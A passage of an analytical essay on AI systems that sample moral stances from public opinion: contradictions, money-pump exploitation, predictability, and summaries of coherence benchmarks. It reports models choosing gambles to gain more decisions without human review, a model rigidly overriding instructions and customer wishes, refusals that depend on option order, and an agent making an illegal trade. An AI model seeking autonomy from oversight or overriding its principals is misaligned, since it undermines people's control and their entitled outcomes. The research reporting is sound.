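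A simple test separates the two faults by keeping only the latest answer to each question and checking whether those answers fit together. On a single yes-or-no question, only one answer remains, so the variation disappears. In the court example, the latest answers are still three independent draws, so they have a 13 in 27 chance of contradicting each other, however often a user asks again.

A system can also contradict itself when its answers never vary. If it follows the majority on each of the court's three questions, it gives the same three answers every time, and those answers are jointly inconsistent. Asking a model the same question many times therefore measures how much its answers vary, and a model can score perfectly on this test while contradicting itself every time.

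The two faults are related, because changing one answer often requires changing others. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises tax cuts in January and more defence spending in June. In September it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere, and if it doesn't, it has to break one of its promises. A person who thinks carefully about her views also takes the others into account when she changes one. When a per-query sampler changes one answer, only chance determines whether the others fit with it.

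The system could avoid this without choosing a person in advance. It could draw each new answer only from people who agree with all its earlier ones. In the court, if it first said there was a valid contract, it would continue with Judges 1 and 3. If it then found a breach, only Judge 3 would remain, and it would have to find the defendant liable. Each judge's full set of answers would come up a third of the time, as if the system had picked a judge at the start. This is whole-outlook sampling in stages, and it works only if the system remembers its earlier answers.

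### A coherent policy with varying verdicts

Defenders of sampling can reply, as they could about checkerboard laws, that the policy is coherent even though the verdicts vary. The system's probabilities are also coherent. If two thirds of the judges accept that there was a contract and two thirds accept that there was a breach, at least one third must accept both, and in this case one third do. A second-order answer that reported all these figures would not contradict itself.

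The reply is correct about the probabilities, but a user who asks about the contract is given only a claim about the contract, which she may later combine with a claim about the breach. If the two claims contradict each other, she cannot act on them together, however sensible the rule that produced them. This standard of coherence is also very easy to meet. A system that tossed a separate coin to accept or reject each claim would follow one rule in every conversation, yet when given a claim and its negation, it would accept both or reject both half the time.

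Sometimes it makes sense to judge the overall policy rather than each action. A goalkeeper who dives left for 60% of penalties and right for the rest may have an excellent strategy, and the dives don't contradict each other because they aren't claims. Decisions about benefits are also actions, but each one depends on a reading of the rules that should apply to the next case as well.

The defence would be stronger if a rational agent could sometimes have good reason to decide by chance and could stand by the result. The economist Peter Diamond described such a case in 1967.

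### Diamond's lottery and the second toss

Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967) replies to a utilitarian argument by John Harsanyi. In the version of Diamond's example given in Bradley and Stefánsson's *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, an impartial person must give a single good to Robbie or Bobbie, who would benefit from it equally. She does not mind who gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose one of them, because a toss gives both a chance.

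Her preference breaks a widely accepted rule of rational choice, that one option cannot be better than another overall if it is no better however things turn out. Whether the coin gives the good to Bobbie or to Robbie, she considers the result exactly as good as choosing either of them directly, so tossing the coin cannot be better overall. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that the chances themselves have value. If a half chance of the good is worth more than half as much as the good itself, then giving each of them a half chance is better than giving one of them the good for certain. They think rationality permits this attitude but does not require it.

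Suppose the coin lands heads, so Bobbie should get the good. If tossing a coin was better than giving Bobbie the good outright, why not toss again? *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) discusses a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children will get a treat. The child who loses reminds her that she prefers a toss to giving the treat to the other child, and asks for another one. The mother can answer that he has had his chance.

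The mother would contradict herself only if her choice had to depend solely on what could still happen. Decision theorists call this assumption consequentialism, in a narrower sense than in ethics. Machina rejects it for agents like her. The losing child's chance is now in the past, but it still bears on what she should do. Before the toss, she preferred to toss and then give the treat to the winner, and she still prefers this afterwards.

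Bradley and Stefánsson explain that a second toss would undo the equal chances that were the reason for the first. If the person tosses again only when the coin favours Bobbie, Robbie's overall chance rises to three quarters and Bobbie's falls to one quarter. They also mention a compatible reason not to toss again, which is that the good belongs to Bobbie once the coin has landed in his favour.

They argue that a fair draw can deserve respect even when breaking it would avoid a loss. Suppose the person could give the good to a third candidate straight away, or accept a small loss to let a coin decide between the other two. She may prefer the coin because it shares the chances more equally. After the toss, she could still avoid the loss by giving the good to the third candidate, but this would take away the benefit she gave the other two by letting the coin decide. On their view, a person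 who cares about chances should keep to the draw, and because she can foresee this, her plan is consistent from the start.

Some dispute this defence of chance. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, defend three requirements for choices made in stages and show that, under standard assumptions, each is equivalent to a property called betweenness. If a person with this property is indifferent between two prospects, she values a coin toss between them the same as either one, so she cannot have Diamond's preference. *Risk-taking and tie-breaking* (2023) argues that even breaking a tie with a coin will often be irrational for someone with a particular kind of risk aversion, since she may value the toss less than either option.

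But even if Diamond and Machina are right, their arguments justify only a single draw whose result the agent then honours. A per-query sampler tosses again every time a question is repeated, which is what the losing child wants. Its earlier answer has no effect on the later one, so it cannot reply that anyone has had their chance.

A developer could fix this by storing the answer to each question and reusing it. The system would then honour every draw, but it would still contradict itself in the court example 13 times in 27, because it drew the three answers separately. The mother's toss settles only one question, and none of her other decisions depends logically on it. To be consistent across connected questions, a system has to settle them all with a single draw and honour it.

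### What follows for each unit of sampling

A fresh draw for every question meets neither requirement, so even a user who never repeats a question will find contradictions. If she asks about five unrelated cases like the one in the court, the chance that she finds no contradiction is only about 4% ((14/27)⁵).

Drawing one person for each conversation removes the contradictions within it. They can return if the user asks about the contract on Monday, the breach on Tuesday and liability on Wednesday, in separate conversations. The three answers are then independent again, with the same 13 in 27 chance of a contradiction. A lawyer preparing a case will notice, because she needs to use the answers together, but someone who is just curious may not.

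Drawing one person for each user protects the lawyer as long as she works alone. If three colleagues each ask one of the questions from their own accounts and put the answers in the same document, the answers can again contradict each other. To prevent this, the system would have to draw one person for the whole firm.

Drawing one person permanently for the whole system avoids the problem for everyone, if that person is consistent. List and Pettit assume perfectly rational individuals and acknowledge that few real people are. A system that faithfully copied a real person would also copy her contradictions, and a developer who corrected them would be starting to decide what the person's views should be.

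If the benefits office drew one caseworker for each applicant, the reasons for each decision would fit together, but decisions for different applicants could still conflict. List and Pettit include public bodies among the groups that have to judge by set principles, and such a body has to defend all its decisions together. The office would therefore need to apply the same reading of the rules to every applicant, and it would then have no need to draw caseworkers.

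## Can a resampling agent be exploited?

A contradiction does little harm until someone can profit from it at the expense of the system or the people it works for. If a system draws a new stance each time, people can ask again until they like the answer, the system can undo its own work, and a trader can keep selling it back what it has just given up.

### Asking again

If a share s of the population holds a view, each draw misses that view with probability 1 − s. The chance that it appears at least once in k independent draws is therefore

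1 − (1 − s)^k

| Share who hold the view | 1 try | 3 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 78% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% |

Suppose 20% of the public want to end state funding for the arts. A campaigner who shares that view and asks a per-query sampler about it ten times has an 89% chance of hearing it at least once. If she keeps asking until she hears it, she needs five tries on average. She can then publish that answer and leave out the others, so what her readers see depends on her persistence and hardly at all on public opinion. If she published all ten answers, about two would support her, and readers would get a rough idea of the real split.

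The harm is modest when only opinions are at stake, because a single quotation from an assistant proves nothing once people know that it samples its stances. Decisions are more serious, because a favourable one often takes effect at once. Suppose 60% of the caseworkers in the benefits office would pay a certain kind of doubtful claim, and the agent draws a caseworker's view afresh for every application. An applicant has a 60% chance of getting the money with one application and a 94% chance with up to three. Applicants can try again after a refusal and stop once they are paid, so repeated draws can only increase what the office pays. The extra money goes to people with the time and knowledge to reapply.

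The longer each draw lasts, the more work it takes to get another. If the system keeps one outlook per conversation, the campaigner has to open ten conversations to get ten draws, and if it keeps one per user, she needs ten accounts.

### Reversals

A resampling agent can also waste its principals' money when no one is trying to take it. Suppose a charity asks an agent to convert an old school hall. Sixty percent of its members want a library and 40% want a youth club. The work has ten steps, and at each one the agent picks a member at random and follows that member's plan. Consecutive picks favor different plans 48% of the time, so the agent changes course an average of 4.3 times over the nine steps after the first, and the chance that it never changes course is below 1%.

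Suppose members value the building they want at 10 and the other at 7, and each change of plan wastes work worth 1 to every member. The last draw determines which building the hall becomes.

| | Value to library supporters | Value to youth club supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Library carried through | 10 | 7 |
| Youth club carried through | 7 | 10 |
| One draw at the start | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| A new draw at every step | 4.5 | 3.9 |

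Both camps would rather have the other camp's building than let the agent keep redrawing its stance. With these values, this holds as long as each change of course causes a loss of more than about 0.42.

The loss also depends on how many steps the software divides the job into. If it consults the agent 100 times instead of ten, the average number of changes rises to about 48, even though nobody's opinion is different. Each change might then waste less work, but the total loss would stay the same only if each wasted about an eleventh as much. A builder who charges for every change of plan would profit from this agent, and if she could also decide how often to ask it for instructions, she could exploit it deliberately.

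### The money-pump argument

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves someone with what she started with, but less money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of an academic with an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much higher. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate post for the same reason. The dean charges her $20 for each exchange. After three exchanges, she has her original offer back and is $60 poorer.

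She can escape this version by looking ahead. She knows that if she held the associate post, she would pay to exchange it for the full professorship. Taking the associate post would therefore return her to the post she started with, minus the fees. She prefers the assistant post to that, so she makes one exchange and stops.

Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to let her keep her professorship. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate post and then, if she refuses again, the assistant post. She knows that she would accept the last offer, because she prefers the assistant post to the professorship. She would also accept the second offer, because refusing it would make her an assistant professor and she would rather be an associate professor. Her first choice is then between paying $20 to stay a full professor and becoming an associate professor.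 She pays, although she could have kept the professorship for free by refusing everything. A longer series of offers can push the payment above $1 million.

Gustafsson concludes that cyclic preferences are irrational. His argument requires the academic to know the whole set-up in advance, because it isn't necessarily irrational to lose money to someone who knows more than you do. It also requires her preferences to stay the same throughout. A per-query sampler doesn't meet the second requirement, because its preferences change with every draw, even though each person it draws may be entirely consistent. Its losses are more like those of someone who sells a house, changes her mind and buys it back at a higher price. She loses money, though she may not have been irrational at any point.

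### Selling to a sampler

A broker can profit from a resampling agent even when there are only two options, so no preference cycle is possible. Suppose a household's agent chooses between a green electricity tariff and a cheaper one. Each month it draws a member of the public and follows that person's preference. The green tariff has 60% support, and everyone would pay a £10 fee to switch to the tariff they prefer. Every month, the broker offers to switch the household to the other tariff for that fee.

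The agent accepts whenever the new draw differs from the last one, which happens 48% of the time, so the broker earns £48 on average from ten offers. With only two offers, there is a 24% chance that the agent switches and then switches back, paying £20 for the tariff it already had. With ten offers, the chance of at least one such round trip is 98%, and it keeps rising with further offers but never reaches 100%.

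An agent that always followed the majority would keep the green tariff and ignore the offers. But it would do worse than a per-query sampler where majorities form a cycle, as they did over Ana, Bob and Carla's colours. If it judged each offer separately, it would pay to exchange red for green, green for blue and blue for red every time, while the sampler would accept all three exchanges only 8 times in 27.

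The dean has to know which posts the academic prefers to which, and he has to make his offers in the right order. The broker only has to know that the agent redraws its outlook, that both outlooks are fairly common, and roughly what the agent would pay under each. He doesn't need to know which outlook the agent holds this month, because he loses almost nothing if an offer is refused and can make it again.

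The exploiter does have to be content with either outcome. Gustafsson points out that a scheme is a poor way to exploit someone if she may reasonably refuse halfway through, because the exploiter may have to give up something he wanted to keep. A broker may not care which tariff a household uses, but an art dealer who tried the same thing with two paintings could be left with the less valuable one.

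For a round trip, he can charge at most what one camp would pay to switch plus what the other would pay to switch back. That amount is tiny if an agent tosses a coin because it barely prefers either option. When a population is deeply divided, both camps may care a great deal, so an agent that samples moral stances is more profitable to exploit than one that breaks ties at random. Looking ahead reduces the loss somewhat, because a person who knew that another draw would replace her next month should pay only what one month on her favourite tariff is worth to her.

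Models that don't sample opinions seem much harder to exploit. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, warn that a counterparty could use a model's cyclic choices to take wealth from its principal. But the models they tested made almost no cyclic choices between assets with different expected returns and risks. *Utility Engineering* (2025) likewise found that preference cycles were rarer in larger models.

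Buchanan and Foster did find a smaller weakness. Moving an option within the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a plainly worse third asset could change how strongly it preferred one of the other two. These effects changed the model's choices only when the options were nearly equal. A seller who controls how the options are presented might gain a little. The tests covered financial risk, with single-token answers, so they provide little evidence about moral stances. Still, a developer who added per-query sampling to a purchasing agent would probably be creating a problem that the underlying model mostly doesn't have.

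Gustafsson considers it irrelevant how often anyone would set such a trap, on the grounds that a person's rationality shouldn't depend on which situations she happens to meet. The frequency matters a good deal to a developer, because an agent with a bank account will meet brokers and could lose money to their fees, while an assistant that only discusses tariffs has no such exposure.

### Memory, stored draws and resolute choice

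One reply is that the agent should remember what it has done. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a LessWrong post, objects that the standard argument works only on an agent that treats each choice as its last. Gustafsson agrees about the standard version, which is why he offers the one with the payment up front.

Memory can protect a sampler from exploitation only if it affects the next draw. If the agent keeps a record that has no effect on the draw, it will know that it is paying for the green tariff a second time and pay anyway. If the record does affect the draw, the agent's answers depend on its earlier ones, and it has given up per-query sampling.

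Storing the first draw gives it up more openly. The agent can save the outlook it drew, or recover it from a seed, and use it until the job is done. The charity would then get one building with no changes of plan, and the broker would collect at most one fee.

A rule against reopening decisions keeps more of the original idea. The agent still samples an answer to each new question, but keeps that answer when the question comes up again, unless there is new information. This stops repeated applications and the monthly switching of tariffs, as long as the agent recognises a reworded question as the same one. It does not stop the three exchanges of colours, because each is a different question, so the agent also needs a rule against buying back anything it has given up.

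Philosophers have a more general defence called resolute choice, which means following a plan even where you would have chosen differently without it. The academic could resolve to keep her professorship and refuse every offer. Gustafsson examines six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all as defences of cyclic preferences. If she sticks to the plan while preferring, all things considered, to abandon it, she acts against her own preference. If adopting the plan changes her preferences, she avoids exploitation because they are no longer cyclic, which tends to support the view that the cycle was the problem. If the plan makes her unable to accept later offers, she has an option that the original problem did not include.

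The academic might instead care about keeping to her plans for its own sake. Gustafsson replies that a past decision gives her no reason to stick to it once the reasons behind it no longer apply. His view is hard to reconcile with Machina's defence of the mother who refuses a second coin toss, because the mother's reason for refusing also lies in the past. She can at least appeal to fairness between her children, while the academic has no similar reason.

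These objections are about whether cyclic preferences can be rational, but a developer can protect a household's money without settling that question. Before any broker calls, the developer can install software that carries out a plan without consulting the model again. The agent still needs a way to choose the plan. If it draws one person's outlook and follows her plan to the end, it is using whole-outlook sampling for the length of the plan.

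### When unpredictability protects

In some situations, an agent that draws again every time is harder to exploit than one that doesn't. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) discusses a simplified penalty kick in which the goalkeeper wants to dive to the side the kicker chooses, and the kicker wants the goalkeeper to dive the other way. If the kicker always goes left, a goalkeeper who notices will always dive left. If both choose sides at random with equal probability, neither can do better by changing, however well they know each other's habits. Game theorists call a randomised plan like this a mixed strategy.

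A penalty kicker's odds of going left or right come from what each player stands to win or lose. If she went left 60% of the time because 60% of spectators favoured it, the goalkeeper could always dive left and guess correctly 60% of the time. She also has to draw again before each kick. If she drew once and kept that side all season, she would soon be as predictable as a kicker who had never drawn at all.

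Icard also gives the case against randomising. If a player can put a probability on each of her opponent's moves, the expected result of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the expected results of its moves, so it can't be better than the best of them. Someone who thinks her opponent in rock-paper-scissors is even slightly more likely to play rock should always play paper. Randomising helps when the opponent may be better at predicting her than she is at predicting him, or when she has no time to work out anything better.

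Random inspection works on the same principle. Suppose a restaurant saves £100 a day by ignoring a hygiene rule, and pays a £600 fine if an inspector catches it. The city can afford one inspection every five days. If the inspector always comes on Friday, the owner can safely break the rule from Monday to Thursday. If each day has a 20% chance of a visit, breaking the rule costs an average of £120 a day in fines, more than the £100 it saves.

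The city can even publish these odds, as long as it keeps the individual draws secret. In *Inspection Games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) describe how an inspector can move first by announcing a strategy and committing to it. In the model in von Stengel's *Recursive inspection games* (2016), if the inspector commits to a random schedule, the inspected party obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. Without that commitment, it sometimes breaks them. The city's inspector applies the same hygiene rule in every restaurant and chooses only where to look at random. The benefits office could likewise choose at random which claims to check while reading the rules the same way for everyone.

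Icard's other argument for randomizing concerns agents with too little memory. A driver will meet 35 stop signs at empty junctions. At each one, there is a 10% chance that a police officer is watching, and the fine for not stopping is 20. Stopping K times costs 1.1^K in wear on the car. Her best plan is to stop 32 times and drive through three times, for an expected cost of 27.1, but she can't follow it if she can't remember what she has already done. Always stopping costs 28.1, while driving through at random 10% of the time has an expected cost of 27.4. A per-query sampler could randomize in the same way to approximate a proportion over many cases, but most AI agents don't need to because they can keep a count.

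An assistant taking a moral stance rarely faces an opponent, as a penalty taker does. A user who correctly predicts what it will say about compulsory voting gains nothing at anyone's expense, so being unpredictable protects no one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues note that a maximal lottery is also the equilibrium of a game, but the players in that game are imaginary and can't profit from a predictable answer.

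People sometimes exploit a known stance. If a grant-making agent is known to favour schools over clinics, some clinics will describe themselves as schools. Drawing a new stance for each application would make this less rewarding, but the agent would also fund or reject honest applicants by luck. Random checks on applicants' claims would discourage false descriptions without changing the agent's priorities.

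Randomising is easier to justify in bargaining. Suppose two agents have to divide £100 or get nothing, and one of them believes that an equal split is fair. If the other side knows that this agent will accept £30, it will offer £30. If it knows that the agent accepts such offers only 70% of the time, it can expect £49 from offering £30 (0.7 × £70), which is less than the £50 it would get from an equal split. Always refusing would also deter low offers, but it would lose every deal with someone who sincerely thought £30 was fair. The agent randomises its response but not its view of fairness, and the odds depend on the money at stake, not on how many people think a 70/30 split is fair.

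## Can people predict and trust a system whose stance varies?

Unpredictability can protect an agent from opponents, but most people who deal with an AI system rely on it and need some idea of what it will do. They can predict how often a sampler will give each answer, but not which answer it will give next. How serious this is depends on who is predicting and on how predictable ordinary models are.

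### Predicting the rate and predicting the next answer

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 doubtful claims of the same kind, and its agent has a 60% chance of paying each one. The finance director can forecast the total cost closely, because 95% of the time the agent will pay between 570 and 630 claims. Insurance companies do the same when they predict how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. But an applicant who needs the money for rent knows only that she has a 60% chance of getting it.

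The applicant can't improve her forecast by studying the agent. If the agent were committed to one reading of the rules, she could predict its decision almost perfectly from a single past decision on a similar claim. But if it samples its answer anew for each query, even 10,000 past decisions give her only a more precise estimate of the 60% probability. The problem gets worse when a plan depends on several answers. If a charity needs to know how the agent will treat ten kinds of claim, each of which splits the caseworkers 60/40, its best guess will be right on all ten only 0.6% of the time.

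If the system kept one caseworker's outlook for each applicant, the first decision an applicant received would be a good guide to her second, but her neighbour's experience still wouldn't help her predict it.

### What an audit takes

Most users can't check whether a system really follows a 60/40 policy. If it says "yes" with probability p, the number of independent answers needed to estimate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is about

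n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For p = 0.6 and a margin of three percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.0009, or about 1,024.

| Margin of error | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 92 |
| 5 points | 369 |
| 3 points | 1,024 |
| 1 point | 9,220 |

An auditor can collect 1,000 answers with a short program. Ajayi and colleagues made about 420,000 calls in the experiment described below, enough to check about 410 questions to within three percentage points. But a user might ask only ten times. If the system's policy is to answer "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, there is a 17% chance that most of her ten answers will be "no" and a 20% chance of a tie. She would need about 190 answers to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that policy from a 50/50 one.

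A committed system is much easier to check. If it says "yes" 59 times in a row, an auditor can be 95% confident that it says "yes" at least 95% of the time.

The auditor also has to know how long the system keeps each outlook it draws. If it keeps one outlook per user, a thousand answers from one account reflect a single draw, so she needs a thousand accounts to observe a thousand draws.

If she had access to the software, she could skip most of this. Ordinary code would probably make the draw, so she could read it and compare its percentages with a survey's. Her report could assure the public that the system samples as advertised, but it wouldn't help an applicant predict the decision on her own application.

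An ordinary model has no such percentages for an auditor to read, and what the auditor finds at one setting may not hold at another. For example, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* reports a 48-point shift with temperature when DeepSeek V3.1 played a trading agent under pressure to make an illegal trade.

### Four conditions for a coherent policy

The main experiment in that paper tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model played an agent that had to decide whether to take a particular action. In the first dilemma, a chemical plant has a growing leak, and the agent has instructions to wait for a legal review before intervening. In the second, the agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who previously turned one down because of the cost. In the third, a customer asks how a financial firm uses personal data, and the agent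 has instructions to send a link instead of answering.

The researchers regard both choices in each dilemma as defensible, so they scored each model on how consistently it chose, not on which side it took. They wrote each dilemma in five different wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. They also wrote versions with extra facts that settle the dilemma, such as a manager's permission to stop the leak. In total, each model completed 3,500 runs per dilemma, or 10,500 overall, all at a temperature of 0.7.

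They scored the models on four conditions:

- Stability: if the wording changes but the relevant facts do not, the agent should act equally often.
- Monotonicity: as the stakes rise, the rate at which the agent acts should keep moving in one direction or stay the same.
- Decisiveness: in any given version, the agent should nearly always act or nearly always hold back.
- Pareto viability: if everyone affected prefers an option and those in charge permit it, the agent should choose it.

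No model met all four conditions in all three dilemmas. At one level of seriousness, rewording alone changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted by 99 percentage points. The largest change for GPT-5.4 was 97 points, and eight of the nine models changed by more than 50 points at least once. Testing only one wording would have given a badly mistaken idea of how these models behave.

Good results in one dilemma didn't carry over to another either. On an overall scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the leak and 0.21 on the data question. The models did better on monotonicity, scoring below 0.9 in only five of the 27 model-dilemma pairs.

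These models are therefore hard to predict even in the finance director's sense, because the rate itself depends on details that shouldn't matter. In the trading example, Llama 3.3 made the illegal trade 89% of the time with some company names and never with others. Three models, including GPT-5, never made the trade in any version, though they may have learned to recognise a published test.

The main experiment used only three scripted dilemmas, each with a single decision, and the researchers present the scores as a demonstration of their method. The experiment gives little idea of how often such large swings occur in ordinary use, but it shows that they can occur when every relevant fact stays the same.

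### How a population sampler would score

Now imagine an ideal sampler that recognises every rewording and knows exactly what share of the public would intervene in each version of the leak. Suppose the share rises as the leak gets worse:

| Seriousness of the leak | Share who would intervene | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.36 |
| 2 | 35% | 0.09 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.04 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.36 |
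| 5 | 95% | 0.81 |

This sampler can get a perfect score for stability because it intervenes equally often whatever the wording. The researchers subtract the differences that chance alone would produce, so random draws don't lower the score. A real sampler might do worse, because people's survey answers can depend on the wording, and a system that copied those answers too closely would also vary with the wording.

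It also passes monotonicity, because the share never falls as the leak gets worse. This holds for any population in which everyone who would act on a small leak would also act on a larger one. But the condition applies only to rates. If the system draws a new person at each of the five levels, there is a 40% chance that it will intervene in one leak and ignore a more serious one. Drawing one person for all five levels would prevent this.

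The score for Pareto viability is 2c − 1, where c is how often the agent chooses the right option in the settled cases. The sampler scores 1 if the whole public would choose the right option, and 0.9 if 5% of people misread the situation.

The sampler fails on decisiveness. At each level the score is 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is the rate at which the agent acts. This equals Rabanser and colleagues' repeatability measure, so a 60/40 split again scores 0.04. The sampler's average over the five levels in the table is 0.33.

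The overall score is the geometric mean of the four results. If the sampler in the table got full marks on the other three conditions, it would score 0.76, just above the highest average for a real model, 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. If the public split 60/40 at every level, the sampler would score 0.45, below the lowest average, 0.53 for GPT-5.4. The comparison favors the sampler because it is imaginary and makes no mistakes. Still, its rates would be much easier to predict from one wording to the next than those of many current models.

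### Does decisiveness assume what is in dispute?

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* presents the four conditions as a minimum for any alignment target, and describes Pareto viability as the only one that involves a moral commitment. Supporters of distributional pluralism can reasonably object that if the target is to intervene 60% of the time, an agent that meets it perfectly scores 0.04 for decisiveness and can raise its score only by missing the target. The paper's more careful claim is that coherence is necessary for targets based on principles, intentions, norms or values. The paper doesn't show that a target based on proportions also requires coherence.

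The paper sets this condition because nobody can predict a choice near 50/50 or explain it on moral grounds. That is a good reason to want decisiveness from an agent whose verdicts affect people one at a time, like the one in the benefits office, but it doesn't apply when a political scientist simulates an electorate.

The score also depends on what counts as a verdict. Suppose an agent tosses a coin between Broome's two patients. It scores 0 if the verdict is which patient gets the kidney, and 1 if the verdict is to hold a lottery. Someone defending the sampler in the benefits office could likewise say that its verdict is always to draw a caseworker, but Broome's defence of lotteries doesn't apply when the office could meet every applicant's claim.

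An agent can get full marks for decisiveness without taking sides, by always referring a disputed case to a human. An agent that always acts also gets full marks. On the data question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always told the customer the details, while Kimi K2.6 followed the instruction to withhold them 85% to 90% of the time. Their overall scores were nearly equal, at 0.81 and 0.80.

Sonnet's result also shows how a firm stance can go wrong. Sonnet scored 1.0 for decisiveness but only 0.43 for Pareto viability. It insisted on giving the details even after the legal team had reported errors in the firm's documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online. The researchers acknowledge that training models to score well could make them rigid, and recommend using the conditions to evaluate models rather than reward them.

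### Whether models have coherent preferences

A model can be decisive about every question and still have inconsistent preferences. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) found fewer preference cycles in larger models, which suggested that this inconsistency was becoming less of a problem. According to Ajayi and colleagues, the models' choices between pairs of outcomes were also stable when repeated, and a utility function could represent them.

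To test whether such preferences carry over to new cases, Ajayi and colleagues turned outcomes from the earlier study into seven-step ladders, each with the original in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. They checked the ladders and kept 100. They then had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each, swapping the order of the two options halfway through.

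A model passes one of these comparisons if it never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. For example, if it prefers a basic clinic to a repaired road in 50% of trials, it fails if it prefers a better-equipped clinic in only 48%. Each model faced 3,000 such tests. On average, the 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1%. Reasoning here means that the model works through the question before answering, and it made a large difference to the GPT-5.4 family:

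| Model | Tests passed without reasoning | Tests passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it, and Mini beat the full-sized model in both columns. This suggests that coherence doesn't simply come with size. But reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

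When GPT-5.4 had to choose between two versions on the same ladder, it chose the better one about 99% of the time. So it could tell which clinic was better, but its choices between clinics and roads didn't reliably reflect this.

The researchers ran the tests at temperature zero, and most models chose the same option nearly every time in any one comparison, so the failures didn't come from deliberate sampling, and changing the temperature wouldn't be an obvious cure. A model that sampled its answers from public opinion could fail this test by chance. Suppose 50% of the public prefer the basic clinic to the road and 55% prefer the better clinic to the road. With only 20 draws for each comparison, there is about a one in three chance that the better clinic will do worse. More draws would remove this error, but not a reversal that a model makes every time.

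The test is strict because one small dip fails it, and most of the curves broadly rose. In a separate check, Ajayi and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 80% of the comparisons and used it to predict the rest. They compared trials in which the AI model had chosen the ladder's outcome with trials in which it hadn't. In about 92% of these pairs, the statistical model gave that choice a higher probability in the trial where the AI model had made it. With the order of the versions shuffled, this fell to 66%. People could therefore predict many of these choices fairly well, even though the preferences behind them were not fully coherent.

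Models did worst on ladders about religion and personal freedom, where people disagree deeply. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be faithfully reproducing contradictions in their training data. If so, ordinary training may already pass on some public disagreement, though not necessarily in the right proportions. The evidence is slight, since only one ladder was about religion and three were about personal freedom.

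*Incoherent by Design?* found contradictions even when models had to reason within a single ethical theory. The researchers gave three small open models three versions of each scenario, translated the responses into formal logic and compared them in pairs. In the worst case, the responses contradicted each other in 78% of the pairs. However, some versions introduced slightly different moral tensions, which could justify some of the differences.

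### Steadier choices under risk

Newer models can be very consistent when the task is a gamble. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15. The tokens had no value outside the experiment. The researchers estimated each model's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount at which it was indifferent between the two options. They then tested whether this amount changed when they repeated the question, swapped the options, rewrote the prompt or added irrelevant information.

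Across fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, the certainty equivalent generally became more stable with each generation. For three recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, its standard deviation over repeated runs was less than 0.04 tokens. Claude Opus 5 was the exception, with a standard deviation of 0.31, and swapping the order of the options changed its certainty equivalent by almost one token.

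Mikaelson and colleagues think the newer models are steadier because they increasingly follow one procedure, calculating expected values and choosing the larger one. A calculation gives the same result however someone words the question. An analysis of written reasoning found that most of the older models had also calculated the expected value when they chose against it, but they more often gave priority to details of the scenario.

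Their explanation doesn't depend on expected value in particular. Some models were just as steady in choosing caution when the prompt said a bad result would close a bridge or cause the authorities to seize a bank. Those scenarios seem to have left only one defensible rule. The models were less steady when the prompt didn't settle whether to maximise a quantity or show restraint. Contested moral questions are more like these cases, so the results for gambles give little assurance that a model's moral stances will be stable.

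A single procedure can also make a model ignore things that matter. In one scenario, an AI system chooses how many decisions it may make without human review. It can accept a guaranteed 34 in every 100, or take a gamble that gives it either 80 or 10. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol took the gamble because its average was 45. Opus 5, whose guaranteed option was 14 rather than 34, turned down the gamble on the grounds that human oversight is valuable and trust should grow gradually. Someone who knew only the numbers could have predicted the first two models' choices more easily, but many people would trust Opus 5 more.

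A model that is steady in one test won't necessarily be steady in another. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral about risk when the average prize was $10, but when it was $10 million, the model would give up about 8% of the average to avoid the gamble. An investor who tried it with a small sum would be misled about how it would handle a large one. The newer Opus 5.5 refused to answer so often that the researchers left it out of their main analysis. It refused the question about unreviewed decisions 89% of the time when the gamble came first, but only 1% of the time when the guaranteed option came first.

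### What inconsistent answers do to users

None of these tests measures how the answers affect people. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) studied this with moral dilemmas like the trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person would save several others. According to *Incoherent by Design?*, ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice, yet the advice still shifted people's judgments, and they underestimated its influence. So users may not give less weight to advice from an unreliable source, especially if they have seen only one answer and don't know that it could have been different.

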